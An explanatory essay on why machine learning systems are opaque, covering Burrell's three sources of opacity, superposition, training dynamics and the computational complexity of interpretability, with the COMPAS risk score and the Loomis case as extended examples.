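# Opacity in machine learning systems: its sources, and what disclosure, explanation and system design can each do about it

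## The three sources of opacity

A machine learning system is opaque to a person who cannot find out how or why it produced an output. In machine learning, a program derives a decision rule from examples, whereas older software follows rules that a programmer wrote. Banks use machine learning systems to judge loan applications, and some courts in the United States use them to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Applicants and defendants often ask the reason for a result and get no answer.

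A machine learning system can be opaque for three reasons. Someone may have an explanation and refuse to share it, the person asking may have the explanation but lack the training to understand it, or nobody may have one, including the engineers. The popular term "black box" covers all three and hides the differences between them, which matter because a remedy for one does not fix the others.

### Models, weights and training

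Suppose a bank wants to know how likely an applicant is to default. A *model* is a mathematical function that takes in facts about the applicant and gives back a number, the *prediction*. A very small one, with invented figures, might look like this:

z = −2 + 0.8 × (missed payments) + 3 × (debt ÷ income) − 0.1 × (years in current job)

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

The second line only squeezes z into the range between 0 and 1, so that p can stand for a probability of default. The numbers −2, 0.8, 3 and −0.1 are the model's *weights*. An applicant with two missed payments, debts worth 40% of her income and six years in her job gets z = 0.2 and p = 0.55. If the bank lends only below 0.20, it turns her down. With a clean payment record her p would have been 0.198, and she would have got the loan. Anyone with a calculator can work that out, which makes this a *readable model*: a person can follow its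 whole decision rule. (Researchers say "interpretable model".)

The bank's weights are set by *training*, not by hand. A program starts with arbitrary weights, predicts the outcomes of thousands of old loans, and measures how far its predictions were from what actually happened. It then adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this until the error stops falling. As the philosopher Kathleen Creel notes in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), this involves at least two algorithms, the one that guides the learning and the one that the learning produces. The first is usually in the textbooks, so a bank can publish it in full without revealing how the second works.

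A *neural network* stacks many small functions of this sort, called "neurons", in layers and feeds the outputs of one layer into the next. A modest network for loans, with 50 facts about each applicant and two layers of 100 neurons before the final output, has 15,100 weights on its connections (50 × 100 + 100 × 100 + 100). The training procedure is much the same as before. But no single weight belongs to "missed payments" any more, because that fact enters the network through 100 different weights, and each neuron in the first layer combines it with the other 49 facts.

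### Burrell's typology and her remedies

In *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) still cites her list.

Under *opacity from secrecy*, a company or state agency knows how its system works, or could find out, but won't disclose it. It may have a good reason, such as keeping spammers from learning how to evade a filter. It may also be protecting a trade secret or hiding conduct that a regulator would punish. Burrell borrows a phrase from the legal scholar Frank Pasquale, who in *The Black Box Society* (2015) used "opacity" to mean "remediable incomprehensibility". The word "remediable" adds to her category the point that this kind of ignorance persists because someone who could end it does not. Pasquale also divides obscurity into actual secrecy, legal secrecy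 and deliberate obfuscation. A statute can lift a duty of confidentiality, but it does much less against obfuscation, because a firm can comply with a disclosure order by burying the one useful page under a million others.

COMPAS, the software some US courts use to estimate a defendant's likelihood of reoffending, is opaque because of secrecy. Doboszewski and Elder, following the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, class it as a black box because it is proprietary, and add that its documentation indicates the model is simple enough to follow. If so, research into the internals of neural networks would not help a defendant with a COMPAS score. Burrell's remedy for secrecy is to open the code to scrutiny, by regulation if necessary. Where publication would do harm, a trusted auditor can examine the system and keep the details confidential.

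*Opacity from lack of expertise*, which Burrell calls technical illiteracy, arises because reading code is a specialist skill that most people lack. She proposes education broad enough that members of the public can judge the systems that affect their chances in life. This is the slowest of her remedies, and someone who must file an appeal within days needs an adviser who can read the documents for them.

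*Opacity from complexity* occurs when even specialists with full access cannot explain in human terms why the model does what it does. Burrell traces it to a mismatch between "mathematical optimization in high-dimensionality" and the way people reason. Each of the loan network's 15,100 weights is one dimension, and training adjusts them together to find the combination with the smallest error, regardless of whether a loan officer could put that combination into words. Burrell illustrates this with small models for recognising handwritten digits and spam.

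To deal with complexity, she suggests keeping machine learning out of certain critical applications or simplifying the model by removing inputs that contribute little. She also suggests testing the system's results for discrimination without examining its internal workings. This checks for harm directly but leaves the system just as opaque. She does not claim that any of these remedies makes a large model fully intelligible, but she holds that revealing even part of an algorithm's internal logic can address worries about fairness.

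A single refusal can involve all three causes. A bank turns down an applicant and declines to tell her why. A court orders it to hand over the model, and her solicitor receives a file of 15,100 numbers that he cannot interpret. He hires a statistician, who understands each operation in the file but still cannot explain why this applicant scored 0.55. The court order dealt with the secrecy and the statistician made up for the solicitor's lack of training, but neither addressed the model's complexity, which became apparent only once the other two obstacles were gone. This illustrates Burrell's main claim that one must recognise which forms of opacity are present in a given application of machine learning before choosing among technical and non-technical remedies.

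### Opaque to whom, and about what

The statistician and the solicitor were looking at the same file, so its opacity depends partly on who is looking. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys 2009) offers more exact terms for this, drawn from the philosophy of computer simulation. A process is epistemically opaque to an agent X at a time t exactly when X does not know, at that time, at least one of its "epistemically relevant elements". It is *essentially* epistemically opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know them all. Only the first definition mentions a time, since X may later overcome ordinary ignorance but not a limit set by X's nature. Burrell's typology identifies where opacity comes from, and Humphreys's definitions add whom a process is opaque to and whether that person could ever overcome it.

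Carlos Zednik, in *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019), reads "could not possibly" as a practical impossibility that depends on the agent's limited time, money and computing power. This matters to anyone who buys or audits a system, because when a lender says that nobody can explain its model, it may be that nobody has paid for the month of work needed to do so. Zednik also insists that no system is opaque in itself, but Hajo Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, observes that authors use the word sometimes for a property of AI systems and sometimes for the situation of the person trying to understand them. A sentence such as "neural networks are opaque" is best taken as shorthand that leaves out who is trying to understand the networks and what they want to know.

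Creel disputes Humphreys's claim that opacity comes partly from speed. She argues that even the simplest calculation on a modern computer runs too fast to follow, yet anyone can inspect it afterwards. The real obstacle is size, since checking a long program line by line could take more than a lifetime. Even a complete check might not help, because a person can follow every step and still not see how the steps together produce the result.

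She explicitly sets secrecy and lack of expertise aside and divides up what is left, according to what a skilled person might fail to know:

- *Functional transparency* is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules that turn inputs into outputs.
- *Structural transparency* is knowledge of how the code carries that algorithm out.
- *Run transparency* is knowledge of what happened on one occasion, with particular hardware and particular data.

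Each can exist without the others. The bank's developers may know which rule they intended while the code reads monthly income as annual income. Or the rule and code may both be sound, but one applicant's blank income field reached the model as a zero. Creel takes her real cases from science. Cosmologists ran the same calculation through two standard software packages and found coding errors that had gone unnoticed. On balloon-borne telescopes, cosmic rays can flip individual bits in the stored data, which reading the code would not reveal. With a neural network of moderate size, she argues, an expert who has the weights can trace every neuron's response to an image and still not know why the network classified it as it did. The expert lacks functional transparency. Creel's distinctions add precision to Burrell's account, because someone who calls a system "too complex" can now specify whether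 they mean the rule, the code or the run. She also shows that the problem predates machine learning, since handwritten climate models become hard to follow once programmers have patched them often enough with fixes that have no theoretical motive.

In *On the opacity of deep neural networks* (2023), Anders Søgaard distinguishes two questions that Burrell's complexity category does not separate. Inference-opacity concerns why a network gives a certain output for a certain input. Training-opacity concerns why the training data produced the weights it did. He counts both as forms of functional opacity in Creel's sense. The refused applicant faces inference-opacity. A regulator who wants to know which old loans taught the model to mark down her postcode faces training-opacity, and answering one question does not answer the other. Training-opacity is difficult to resolve because the effect of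 a training case depends on the state of the network when it arrives. Two networks that start from different random weights will therefore differ in which cases shaped them most, even if they train on the same cases in the same order.

Vincent Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, classifies opacity by who lacks the knowledge. Opacity is *shallow* when the affected person does not know why the system refused her a credit card but the bank could find out. It is *standard* when the experts do not know either, even after research. *Deep* opacity concerns data, not deep neural networks. No analyst can know everything that a dataset might reveal under future methods or in combination with other datasets, so nobody can give fully informed consent to its use or guarantee that it will stay anonymous. This is Müller's real addition to Burrell's typology, which has no category for it. He also objects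 that she defines opacity in general by what the recipient of a decision cannot tell, which fits only the shallow case. This is a fair criticism of her opening definition, but her typology also covers systems too complex for experts to understand.

Müller adds that a person who asks why they were refused usually wants a justification, meaning reasons that would make the refusal fair. Even a perfect causal account of 15,100 weights might not contain one.

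### Disclosure, explanation and two senses of architecture

*Disclosure* means giving someone information about a system that its owner already holds, such as the code, the weights or the error rates. *Explanation* means producing a new, simpler account of a model, or of one decision, for a person who needs it. For the loan model with four weights, disclosure is nearly enough, because people can more or less understand the model by reading its formula. For the network, disclosure lets more people see the 15,100 numbers but doesn't help them understand how it works. In *Seeing without knowing*, Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford criticise the assumption that people who can see a system can also understand and govern it.

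Gilad Abiri's *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) discusses the example of Anthropic, which trains its Claude models against a written list of principles. Abiri grants that such principles, if open to public debate, could make a system's general rules easier to scrutinise. But they do little for a person who wants the reasoning behind one particular output.

Disclosure can be useful even when a model is complex. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *The Black Box is Usually a Choice* distinguishes "hard to explain fully" from "impossible to scrutinise at all". Engineers who cannot account for a given output can still state what data the system used and how often it errs. Explanation carries a risk that disclosure of genuine records does not, because an explanation can be plausible without being *faithful*, that is, without describing what the model actually computed. For example, a refusal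 letter may cite low income when the model's output depended on something else.

The word "architecture" also needs care, because engineers use it for two things. *Model architecture* is the form of the model itself, such as a formula with four weights or a layered network. It determines whether a person can read the model at all. People choose it before training begins. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, reports Humphreys's later view that humans build the hardware, the software and the architecture, and the computer then constructs the details of the internal representations. A bank that picks the network over the formula has therefore accepted some opacity in advance. *Opacity by construction* is the part that follows from the kind of model chosen and remains after the best available explanation, and only a different model removes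 it.

*System architecture* is the software, limits, checks and people that an organisation places around the model. The bank might cap the size of loan that the model can approve alone, or send every applicant with a p between 0.15 and 0.25 to a loan officer. These measures can make the network safer to use without making it easier to read. Doboszewski and Elder defend a similar approach for astronomy. They would trust opaque methods of reconstructing black hole images only where other methods provide independent checks on the results, and they see little need for explainable methods in such settings. Checks that good are harder to get in lending, because the bank never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

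## Why a trained neural network is hard to read

The refused applicant's statistician had all 15,100 weights and understood every operation on them, but he still could not explain her score. Part of the difficulty was the number of weights. The rest came from what the weights stand for, how training set them, and how much computation it can take to answer even a precise question about them.

### The number of parts

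Burrell's network for recognising handwritten digits is small. It takes in a 64-pixel picture, passes the pixel values to 25 neurons in a middle layer (the "hidden units"), and gives ten outputs, one for each digit. It therefore has 64 × 25 + 25 × 10 = 1,850 connection weights. Someone reading one weight a second would finish in about half an hour, but would need about a thousand years to read all the weights of a language model with 32 billion.

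A city's telephone directory may have a million entries and still be easy to read, because each entry means something by itself and a reader can go straight to the one she needs. A network's weights can't be read one at a time like this. As in the loan network, each input feeds every neuron in the next layer, so explaining why the network answered "7" involves most of the 1,850 weights at once.

### Parts without an intended meaning

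A programmer who writes a lending program by hand decides what each variable represents, such as the number of missed payments. Nobody does this for the hidden units of a neural network, and training can divide the computation among them in any way that reduces the error.

Burrell drew each of the 25 hidden units in her digit recogniser as a small picture of the areas it responds to. The pictures showed no recognisable parts, such as the horizontal bar, closed loop or diagonal stroke that a person dividing up the task might look for. When she ran the same training program again on the same data, she got a different set of hidden units, because the weights start from small random numbers. Some of this freedom is only in the order of the units. Swapping two hidden units along with their connections leaves the outputs exactly the same, so the 25 units can be ordered in about 1.6 × 10^25 ways.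 But because the units themselves can also differ, an analyst who has worked out what unit 7 does has learned about only one trained network. If a bank retrains its model every quarter, she may have to start again each time.

A model without a hidden layer can also be hard to read, as Burrell's other experiment shows. Her spam filter is a linear model, the same form as the loan formula with four weights. It has a dictionary of 1,899 words with one weight each, adds up the weights of the words that occur in an email, and marks the email as spam if the total passes a threshold. Every weight is visible, and the words that count most heavily towards spam include "our", "click", "remove", "guarantee" and "visit". Burrell gave the filter a scam email, which it classed as spam. After she took out the mentions of money and the word "please", it classed the email as legitimate.

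"It mentioned money and said please" is a faithful explanation of the first verdict, since those words did tip the total, but it is a strange one. A person recognises a scam by its story, in which a stranger has a fortune and needs an urgent favour. The filter discards word order, so it can't use the story, and "our" is hardly a sign of fraud. Burrell's edit also may not have been the only one that would have worked. When many small weights add up to a verdict, several different deletions may reverse it, and the list of weights doesn't identify one of them as *the* reason. A model with a simple form can therefore still be hard to read when the list is long.

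### Several concepts in the same neurons

Each weight in the spam filter belongs to one word, but a neuron in a network may not correspond to a single concept. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports that some neurons in image models do correspond to single concepts, but that such neurons seem rare in large language models. The paper proposes that networks store more concepts than they have neurons, as overlapping patterns of activity, and calls this *superposition*.

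Two neurons and three concepts are enough to show how it works. Suppose that a lending network has to keep track of three uncommon facts about an applicant: a recent divorce (A), a seasonal job (B) and a guarantor (C). The values of the two neurons are coordinates on a plane, and each concept is a direction on that plane, 120 degrees from the other two:

A = (1, 0)  B = (−0.5, 0.87)  C = (−0.5, −0.87)

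The network stores the facts about an applicant by adding up the directions of the concepts that are present. It reads a concept back by multiplying the stored values by that concept's coordinates and adding the results. A direction multiplied by itself in this way gives 1, and two different directions give −0.5, the cosine of 120 degrees. A final step, called a ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero.

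| Concepts present | Values of the two neurons | Read back as A, B, C | After removing negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| B | −0.5, 0.87 | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| A and B | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Although three concepts share two neurons, the network recovers a concept perfectly when it is the only one present. When two are present, each is recovered at half strength. When all three are present, they cancel out, and the applicant looks the same as someone to whom none of them applies. Elhage and colleagues call this kind of disturbance "interference". They write the whole procedure as ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where x lists the concepts present, the columns of W are the directions, and b is a constant for each concept, here zero.

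The shared arrangement is more accurate when the concepts are rare. If each applies to 1% of applicants, independently of the others, two or more coincide in about 3 cases out of 10,000, and the average squared error is about 0.00015. A network that used one neuron for A, another for B and a constant value of 0.01 for C would have an error of 0.0099, about 65 times as large. If each concept applied to half of all applicants, the shared arrangement would be less accurate, with an error of 0.56, compared with 0.25 for a network that had separate neurons for A and B and always output 0.5 for C.

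Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress 20 artificial concepts of unequal importance into five dimensions and then recover them. When all the concepts were always present, the networks kept the five most important and dropped the rest. As the concepts became rarer, the networks stored more of them, at first in pairs pointing in opposite directions. A purely linear network, which lacks the step that sets negative values to zero, never stored more than five.

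The network is hard to read because a neuron's value no longer identifies a concept. In the example, a value of −0.5 in the first neuron could mean a seasonal job or a guarantor. But a neuron can respond to several concepts without superposition. Two concepts can lie at an angle to the axes of two neurons, so that each neuron responds to both, and an analyst who found the right rotation could separate them completely. In superposition, as with three concepts in two neurons, no rotation gives each concept its own axis.

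Elhage and colleagues showed that superposition can arise from ordinary training, but they designed the networks and data for their experiments and say it is very unclear what carries over to real networks. Their work does not show how much of a commercial model's opacity comes from superposition. In 2026, researchers still disputed whether neurons really mix unrelated concepts, even as many used tools called sparse autoencoders to separate those concepts.

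### Training as a source of opacity

The finished weights are hard to read, and Stein and Raidl (2026) argue in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* that the process that produced them is also hard to understand. They treat training as a complex dynamical system, like the weather or an animal population. The weights are the system's state, the learning algorithm changes them step by step, and the training data are the environment.

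Training creates feedback between a neural network's weights, even when there are only two. Suppose the prediction is a × b × x, and the network is trained on a single case in which x is 1 and the right answer is 1. The squared error is (1 − ab)². Each step of training changes a in proportion to 2b(1 − ab) and b in proportion to 2a(1 − ab). The size of each weight's step thus depends on the other weight, and each step alters the next one for both. Any pair of weights whose product is 1 fits the case perfectly, and the starting point determines which pair training reaches. From a = 0.1 and b = 1, small steps lead to about a = 0.79 and b = 1.27. From a = 1 and b = 0.1, they lead to the same two values in reverse, so the best explanation for why a is 0.79 in the first case is where training started.

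In a real network, each weight may depend in this way on millions of others. Stein and Raidl suggest that this may be why researchers struggle to find a usable theory of how individual weights move in networks of realistic size. Researchers therefore generalise from experiments, which have the usual weaknesses. Some researchers set up tests to favour the result they hope for, or use concepts too vague to measure, and some published findings do not replicate.

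Training is also sensitive to the starting weights, which programmers draw at random from a probability distribution. Stein and Raidl hold that the choice of distribution matters more than the exact numbers drawn. They cite Kaiming He and colleagues (2015), who started the same network from two bell-shaped distributions that differed in one parameter. In one task, training succeeded from the first and never converged from the second. Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio (2010) found that a similar change could shift the error on new cases by up to 12%. Stein and Raidl count these as small changes with large effects, but admit that this depends on what counts as small. Changing a parameter that rescales every starting weight is arguably not a small change.

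Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang (2017) altered a single training image too slightly for the eye to detect, and the retrained model reversed its predictions on 16 of 30 test images. They chose the alteration to do damage, and a random one would normally matter far less, but nobody could have predicted the effect by inspecting the images. The order of the data also matters. According to *On the opacity of deep neural networks*, two identical copies of an untrained network that see the same data in a different order will be shaped by different data points.

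A meteorologist cannot measure the whole atmosphere, but someone training a network can record everything, including the starting weights, the data and the code. She still lacks what Stein and Raidl call *pragmatic understanding*, the ability to predict roughly what a choice will lead to without running the training. Because feedback and these sensitivities are fundamental to how networks learn, they conclude that some sources of opacity "may be irreducible". They add that it might be unrealistic to look for ways to reduce opacity other than building interpretable models from the outset.

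The argument is stronger for the training process than for the finished model. A linear spam filter trained in small steps also has feedback, since the correction to one word's weight depends on the weights of all the other words in the email, yet the finished filter has one visible weight per word. Feedback alone is therefore not enough to make a model unreadable. A bank that wants to know what its model does today can also study the model directly, without retracing its training. Feedback is more of a problem for a regulator who asks which old loans led the model to mark down a postcode. The direct way to find out is to retrain the model without some of those loans, which the bank can do properly only if it kept the data, their order, the code and the starting weights.

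### Questions that take too long to answer

Suppose the statistician gives up on a general understanding of the network and asks only questions with exact answers, such as what is the smallest change to the application that would have got the applicant her loan. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) works out how much computation such questions require for linear models, neural networks and decision trees, when every input and output is a yes or a no. A decision tree puts a case through a series of yes-or-no questions until it reaches an answer.

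In the table, "easy" means the computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. "Hard" means that, if computer scientists' standard assumptions are right, no method can guarantee an exact answer within such a time for every model of that kind.

| Question | Linear model | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that reverses the decision? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
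| What is the smallest set of facts that settles the decision, whatever the other facts are? | Easy | Hard | Harder still |
| If some facts are unknown, how many ways of filling them in lead to a yes? | Hard, but easy to approximate | Easy | Hard, even to approximate |

The first question is easy for a linear model because each fact has one weight. One can rank the facts by how far reversing each would move the total towards the other verdict, then reverse them in that order until the decision changes. Burrell's edit to the scam email worked on the same principle. In a network, the effect of one fact depends on the others, so no fixed ranking exists. Decision trees do badly on the second question, although people generally consider them readable. The answers along a case's path through the tree always settle the decision, but finding the shortest set of answers that does so is hard. A refused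 applicant can usually manage with a set that is a little too long.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) asked similar questions about the inside of a network in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*. Many researchers look for *circuits*, small groups of neurons that produce a given behaviour by themselves. Finding a circuit below a given size that reproduces the network's output for one input is computationally hard, and finding one that does so for all possible inputs is harder still. Settling for a circuit that is only close to the smallest does not generally make the search easier, and neither does keeping the network shallow.

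Some more modest requests are easy. Adolfi and colleagues give a fast method for finding a circuit that reproduces one output and contains at least one neuron whose removal would change it. The method removes neurons one at a time until the output changes, then puts the last one back. The resulting circuit may contain many neurons that contribute nothing, and it isn't guaranteed to match the network on other inputs. Adolfi and colleagues think this explains why circuits that look faithful in tests sometimes fail on other cases.

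These are worst-case results. Barceló and colleagues prove that the smallest change is hard to find by showing how to turn a graph problem known to be hard into a network, so that a method that worked quickly on every network would also solve the graph problem quickly. The network a bank has trained on old loans may not be one of the difficult ones. Computer programs routinely solve large practical instances of problems that are hard in the same sense, and Adolfi and colleagues point out that researchers can translate some circuit problems into a form these programs accept.

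How long an answer takes also depends on the exact question. With 50 yes-or-no facts about an applicant, there are about 10^15 possible applications, and checking them all at a million a second would take some 36 years. But an applicant has little use for advice to change 20 things about herself. If the statistician considers changes to at most three facts, he has 20,875 combinations to check, which takes a fraction of a second. Checking every case to show that five particular facts settle the decision, whatever the other 45 are, would take more than a year at the same speed.

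Whether trained networks are generally easier to interpret than the worst case remains an open question. Adolfi and colleagues accept that training might produce some helpful internal structure, but they judge that the evidence so far is against it. They still say that their results "should not paralyze" attempts to interpret networks. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that computing time is an imperfect measure of how well people can understand a model. For example, a computer can almost instantly find the smallest edit that gets a scam email past Burrell's filter, but the person reading the answer may still not understand how the word "please" relates to fraud.

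## How to tell which kind of opacity a system has

A lender's model may be opaque for one reason to a manager who asks what data trained it, and for another to an applicant who asks why it refused her. A diagnosis therefore has to begin with one thing that a particular person needs to know. For each such thing, there are three questions to ask, in this order:

1. Does anyone have the answer, or a way to look it up, and refuse to share it?
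2. Could a specialist with the code, the weights, the training data and the logs find the answer in a reasonable time?
3. If not, would a readable model do the same job as well?

If someone has the answer and won't share it, the opacity comes from secrecy and the remedy is disclosure. Secrecy is the first thing to check, because asking takes little effort and outsiders can only guess what a specialist would find in files they have never seen. If nobody is withholding anything and a specialist could find the answer, the person asking needs an adviser, or someone has to pay for work that nobody has done yet. If even a specialist couldn't find the answer, the opacity comes from complexity. The organisation can then switch to a readable model if one performs as well. Otherwise it has to control the use of a model that it can't explain.

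Secrecy can hide complexity, as the solicitor found after winning a court order and receiving 15,100 numbers. So someone who is refused disclosure should still ask what a specialist could do with the files in a reasonable time. How long is reasonable depends on how soon they have to act.

### An invented lender

Suppose a lender receives 10,000 applications a month and scores them with a neural network bought from a supplier. The network has 50 inputs and 15,100 weights, like the bank's. Reviewers later check the complete files and find that 5% of the decisions, or 500 a month, were wrong. The lender has the applications and scores and can run the network, but only the supplier has the weights and training data. The lender's managers want to know three things about the network.

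*Which data trained it?* The supplier knows or could look it up, so this opacity comes from secrecy. A reply that neural networks are too complex for anyone to explain doesn't answer the question, even if it is true, because the supplier can list its data sources without explaining the network. If the supplier has thrown its records away, nobody can answer, and the managers should require record-keeping in the next contract.

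The question "Why did the lender refuse this applicant?" breaks up into smaller questions, which can involve different kinds of opacity. The lender can check its logs to see whether her income reached the network as a zero. Anyone who can run the network can halve her debts in the application and see whether she gets the loan. But how her 50 facts together produced her score is opaque because of complexity, as it was for the bank's applicant and her statistician.

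To find out whether a readable model would do as well, the lender has to try one. It can train a points score on its own past loans and have both models score the same new applications. If the points score gets 5.2% of decisions wrong, the network makes 20 fewer wrong decisions a month, but nobody can fully explain its 10,000 decisions. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, suggests requiring any organisation that introduces an opaque model to report how accurate readable ones are. A buyer would then have this comparison before paying.

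*How will it treat a new kind of applicant?* If people who earn their living through delivery apps start to apply, the supplier can disclose whether the training data contained any. A specialist can invent such applicants and check their scores, though 50 facts combine in too many ways to test them all. With a readable model, the lender could see in advance which rule applies to them. But the lender can't learn from any of this whether they will repay. That is ordinary ignorance about the world, since nobody knows until some of them have borrowed.

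### Two common misdiagnoses

A supplier that is keeping details of a system secret may say the system is too complex to explain, because complexity seems like nobody's fault. One test is to ask only for things the supplier can provide without explaining how the system works, such as the list of inputs, the origin of the data, the error rates, and permission to run test cases. If complexity is the only obstacle, the supplier can provide all of these.

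Rudin similarly writes that people at least know which variables a complicated public model uses and what form it takes, whereas they may not even be able to submit a case to a simple proprietary one. She adds that firms have a reason to make secret models complicated, because someone might work out a very simple one from its results. A claim of secrecy may also be hard to test. Tran (2026) writes in *Brokerage in the Black Box* that firms can block or delay access by invoking trade-secret protection under the European Union's AI Act with very little proof.

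A buyer can make the opposite mistake and assume that a system is understandable because its weights are published. If the lender replaces its network with one whose weights anyone can download, its compliance officer may record the new system as transparent. The change removes the secrecy, but she hasn't yet asked what a specialist could learn from the weights. Burrell had every weight of her digit recogniser and still found no recognisable parts in it. Publication does let outsiders run whatever tests they like.

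### COMPAS and the Loomis case

COMPAS, the risk score that some US courts use, shows how much the diagnosis of opacity depends on the question being asked. Prosecutors in Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis with five offences connected with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part in the shooting and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included three COMPAS scores on a scale from one to ten, all of them high. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record under supervision and the risk assessment. The judge imposed six years of confinement and five of supervision.

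In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the accuracy of his scores because their maker, Northpointe, treated the formula as a trade secret. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld his sentence. It noted that he could check the 21 questions and answers about his history, including an entry of 12 previous arrests, and could argue that other information showed the scores to be wrong. He could not check how Northpointe weighed the answers, but the court accepted this because the sentencing judge had independent grounds for the sentence.

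The opacity of the weighting therefore came from secrecy. But Loomis's expert witness also pointed out that the court did not know which population COMPAS was comparing him with, or even whether it was from Wisconsin. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin found that COMPAS used a national sample and that nobody had completed a study of how well its scores worked in Wisconsin. No one was withholding that information, and a statistician could have worked it out from the state's scores and arrest records without seeing the formula.

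The court required sentencing reports containing COMPAS scores to warn judges about the undisclosed weights, the lack of a Wisconsin study, the doubts that some studies had raised about minority offenders, and the need to keep rechecking such tools as populations change. Judges who read the warning learn that the weights are secret, but not what they are. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017, according to SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*.

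Sometimes a single sentence of disclosure would be enough. According to Rudin, COMPAS does not consider the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to account for it themselves, and she thinks many may not know this. A judge who assumes the score already includes seriousness may give it too little weight.

### ProPublica's analysis and the replies

In May 2016, a few weeks before the Wisconsin ruling, the news organisation ProPublica published *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016), which compared the scores of more than 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with what happened to them over the next two years. According to Privacy International's summary, *ProPublica analysis finds bias in COMPAS criminal justice risk scoring system*, COMPAS made errors at about the same overall rate for black and white defendants. But it wrongly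 marked black defendants as likely to reoffend at twice the rate for white defendants, and more often wrongly marked white defendants as low risk. Northpointe disputed the charge of bias, using a different definition of fairness. It gave ProPublica the basics of its formula, which included education and employment, but withheld the calculations.

ProPublica could compare error rates without the formula because the comparison requires only scores and outcomes. Errors in those data can still make the comparison wrong. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, reports an important error in the datasets that ProPublica built to study reoffending within two years.

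ProPublica also made a claim about the inside of COMPAS. It fitted its own statistical model to the scores and concluded that being black raised a defendant's score even after allowing for criminal history and sex. That model assumed that the score changes by the same amount with each year of age. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, tested the assumption by reconstructing part of COMPAS. Northpointe's documentation gives the form of the score for violent reoffending, with the weights left out:

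score = −w₁ × age − w₂ × age at first arrest + w₃ × history of violence + w₄ × vocational and educational problems + w₅ × history of noncompliance

The general score has a similar form. Rudin and colleagues looked for people with no known criminal history whose current arrest was their first. Their current age and age at first arrest are the same, and as far as the data showed, every term except the two for age should be at its lowest. If the documentation is right, the lowest scores at each age should therefore lie on a straight line.

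In Rudin and colleagues' reconstruction of COMPAS, the general score depends nonlinearly on age. The age part of the score falls by 0.56 between 20 and 30, but by only 0.21 between 55 and 65. Age and race are correlated in these data, so if a model gets the effect of age wrong, the error may appear as an effect of race. Rudin and colleagues conclude that COMPAS does not necessarily depend on race beyond its correlations with age and criminal history. They don't claim to have shown that it is independent of race, and they admit that only Northpointe could confirm their reconstruction.

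They found that a model based on age alone is as "unfair" as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure. Their objection doesn't refute the difference in error rates, but it makes that difference less informative about the formula.

### Was it secrecy or complexity?

Rudin attributes COMPAS's opacity to secrecy, because experts designed it by hand and its documentation points to a readable model. However, her reconstruction of COMPAS contradicts the same documentation on age, so the documentation supports only a tentative conclusion that COMPAS is simple.

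Rudin and colleagues call COMPAS complicated because it uses 137 pieces of information. If a clerk has a 1% chance of mistyping each one, about three-quarters of questionnaires will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁷ ≈ 0.75). That is a serious practical problem, but a specialist with the formula could recompute a score and find the mistake. The evidence still better supports secrecy than complexity as the reason a defendant can't find out how COMPAS arrived at his score.

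Other researchers have asked whether anyone needs so complicated a score. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid (2018) found that a formula with two inputs, a defendant's age and number of previous convictions, predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS. Rudin gives a list of three rules that a computer program called CORELS derived from the Broward County data:

- If the defendant is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
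- Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The list and COMPAS have similar rates of both kinds of error on those data. This suggests that a readable model would do as well, at least for predicting arrests in one Florida county. The similarity doesn't show that COMPAS is simple inside or that it uses the same facts as the list. Two models that are each right about 65% of defendants can disagree about as many as 70% of them if they make their mistakes on different people. Loomis therefore can't learn from the rule list why he got his scores.

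The dispute about complexity is less important because, even if COMPAS turned out to be too complex for a specialist to explain, courts could use a three-line rule instead. Rudin thinks they haven't because there is no obvious way to make money from a rule that anyone can copy.

### Must a simpler explanation be wrong?

Unlike COMPAS, the lender's network is complex, and its managers may hope to explain it with a simpler model that imitates it. Rudin argues that such explanations "must be wrong". If the simpler model matched the network on every possible application, the lender could use it instead, so if the lender still needs the network, the two must sometimes differ. A simpler model that agrees with the network 90% of the time would misreport the network's decision on 1,000 of the lender's applications each month.

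The lender could find those 1,000 by comparing the two models' predictions. Rudin also raises a more serious problem, that two models can make the same prediction from different factors. A simple model built to explain a reoffending score might predict arrest because a defendant is black, while the original uses age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. It would then be false to say that the original score depends on race, even though the predictions match. Rudin thinks ProPublica made this mistake about COMPAS.

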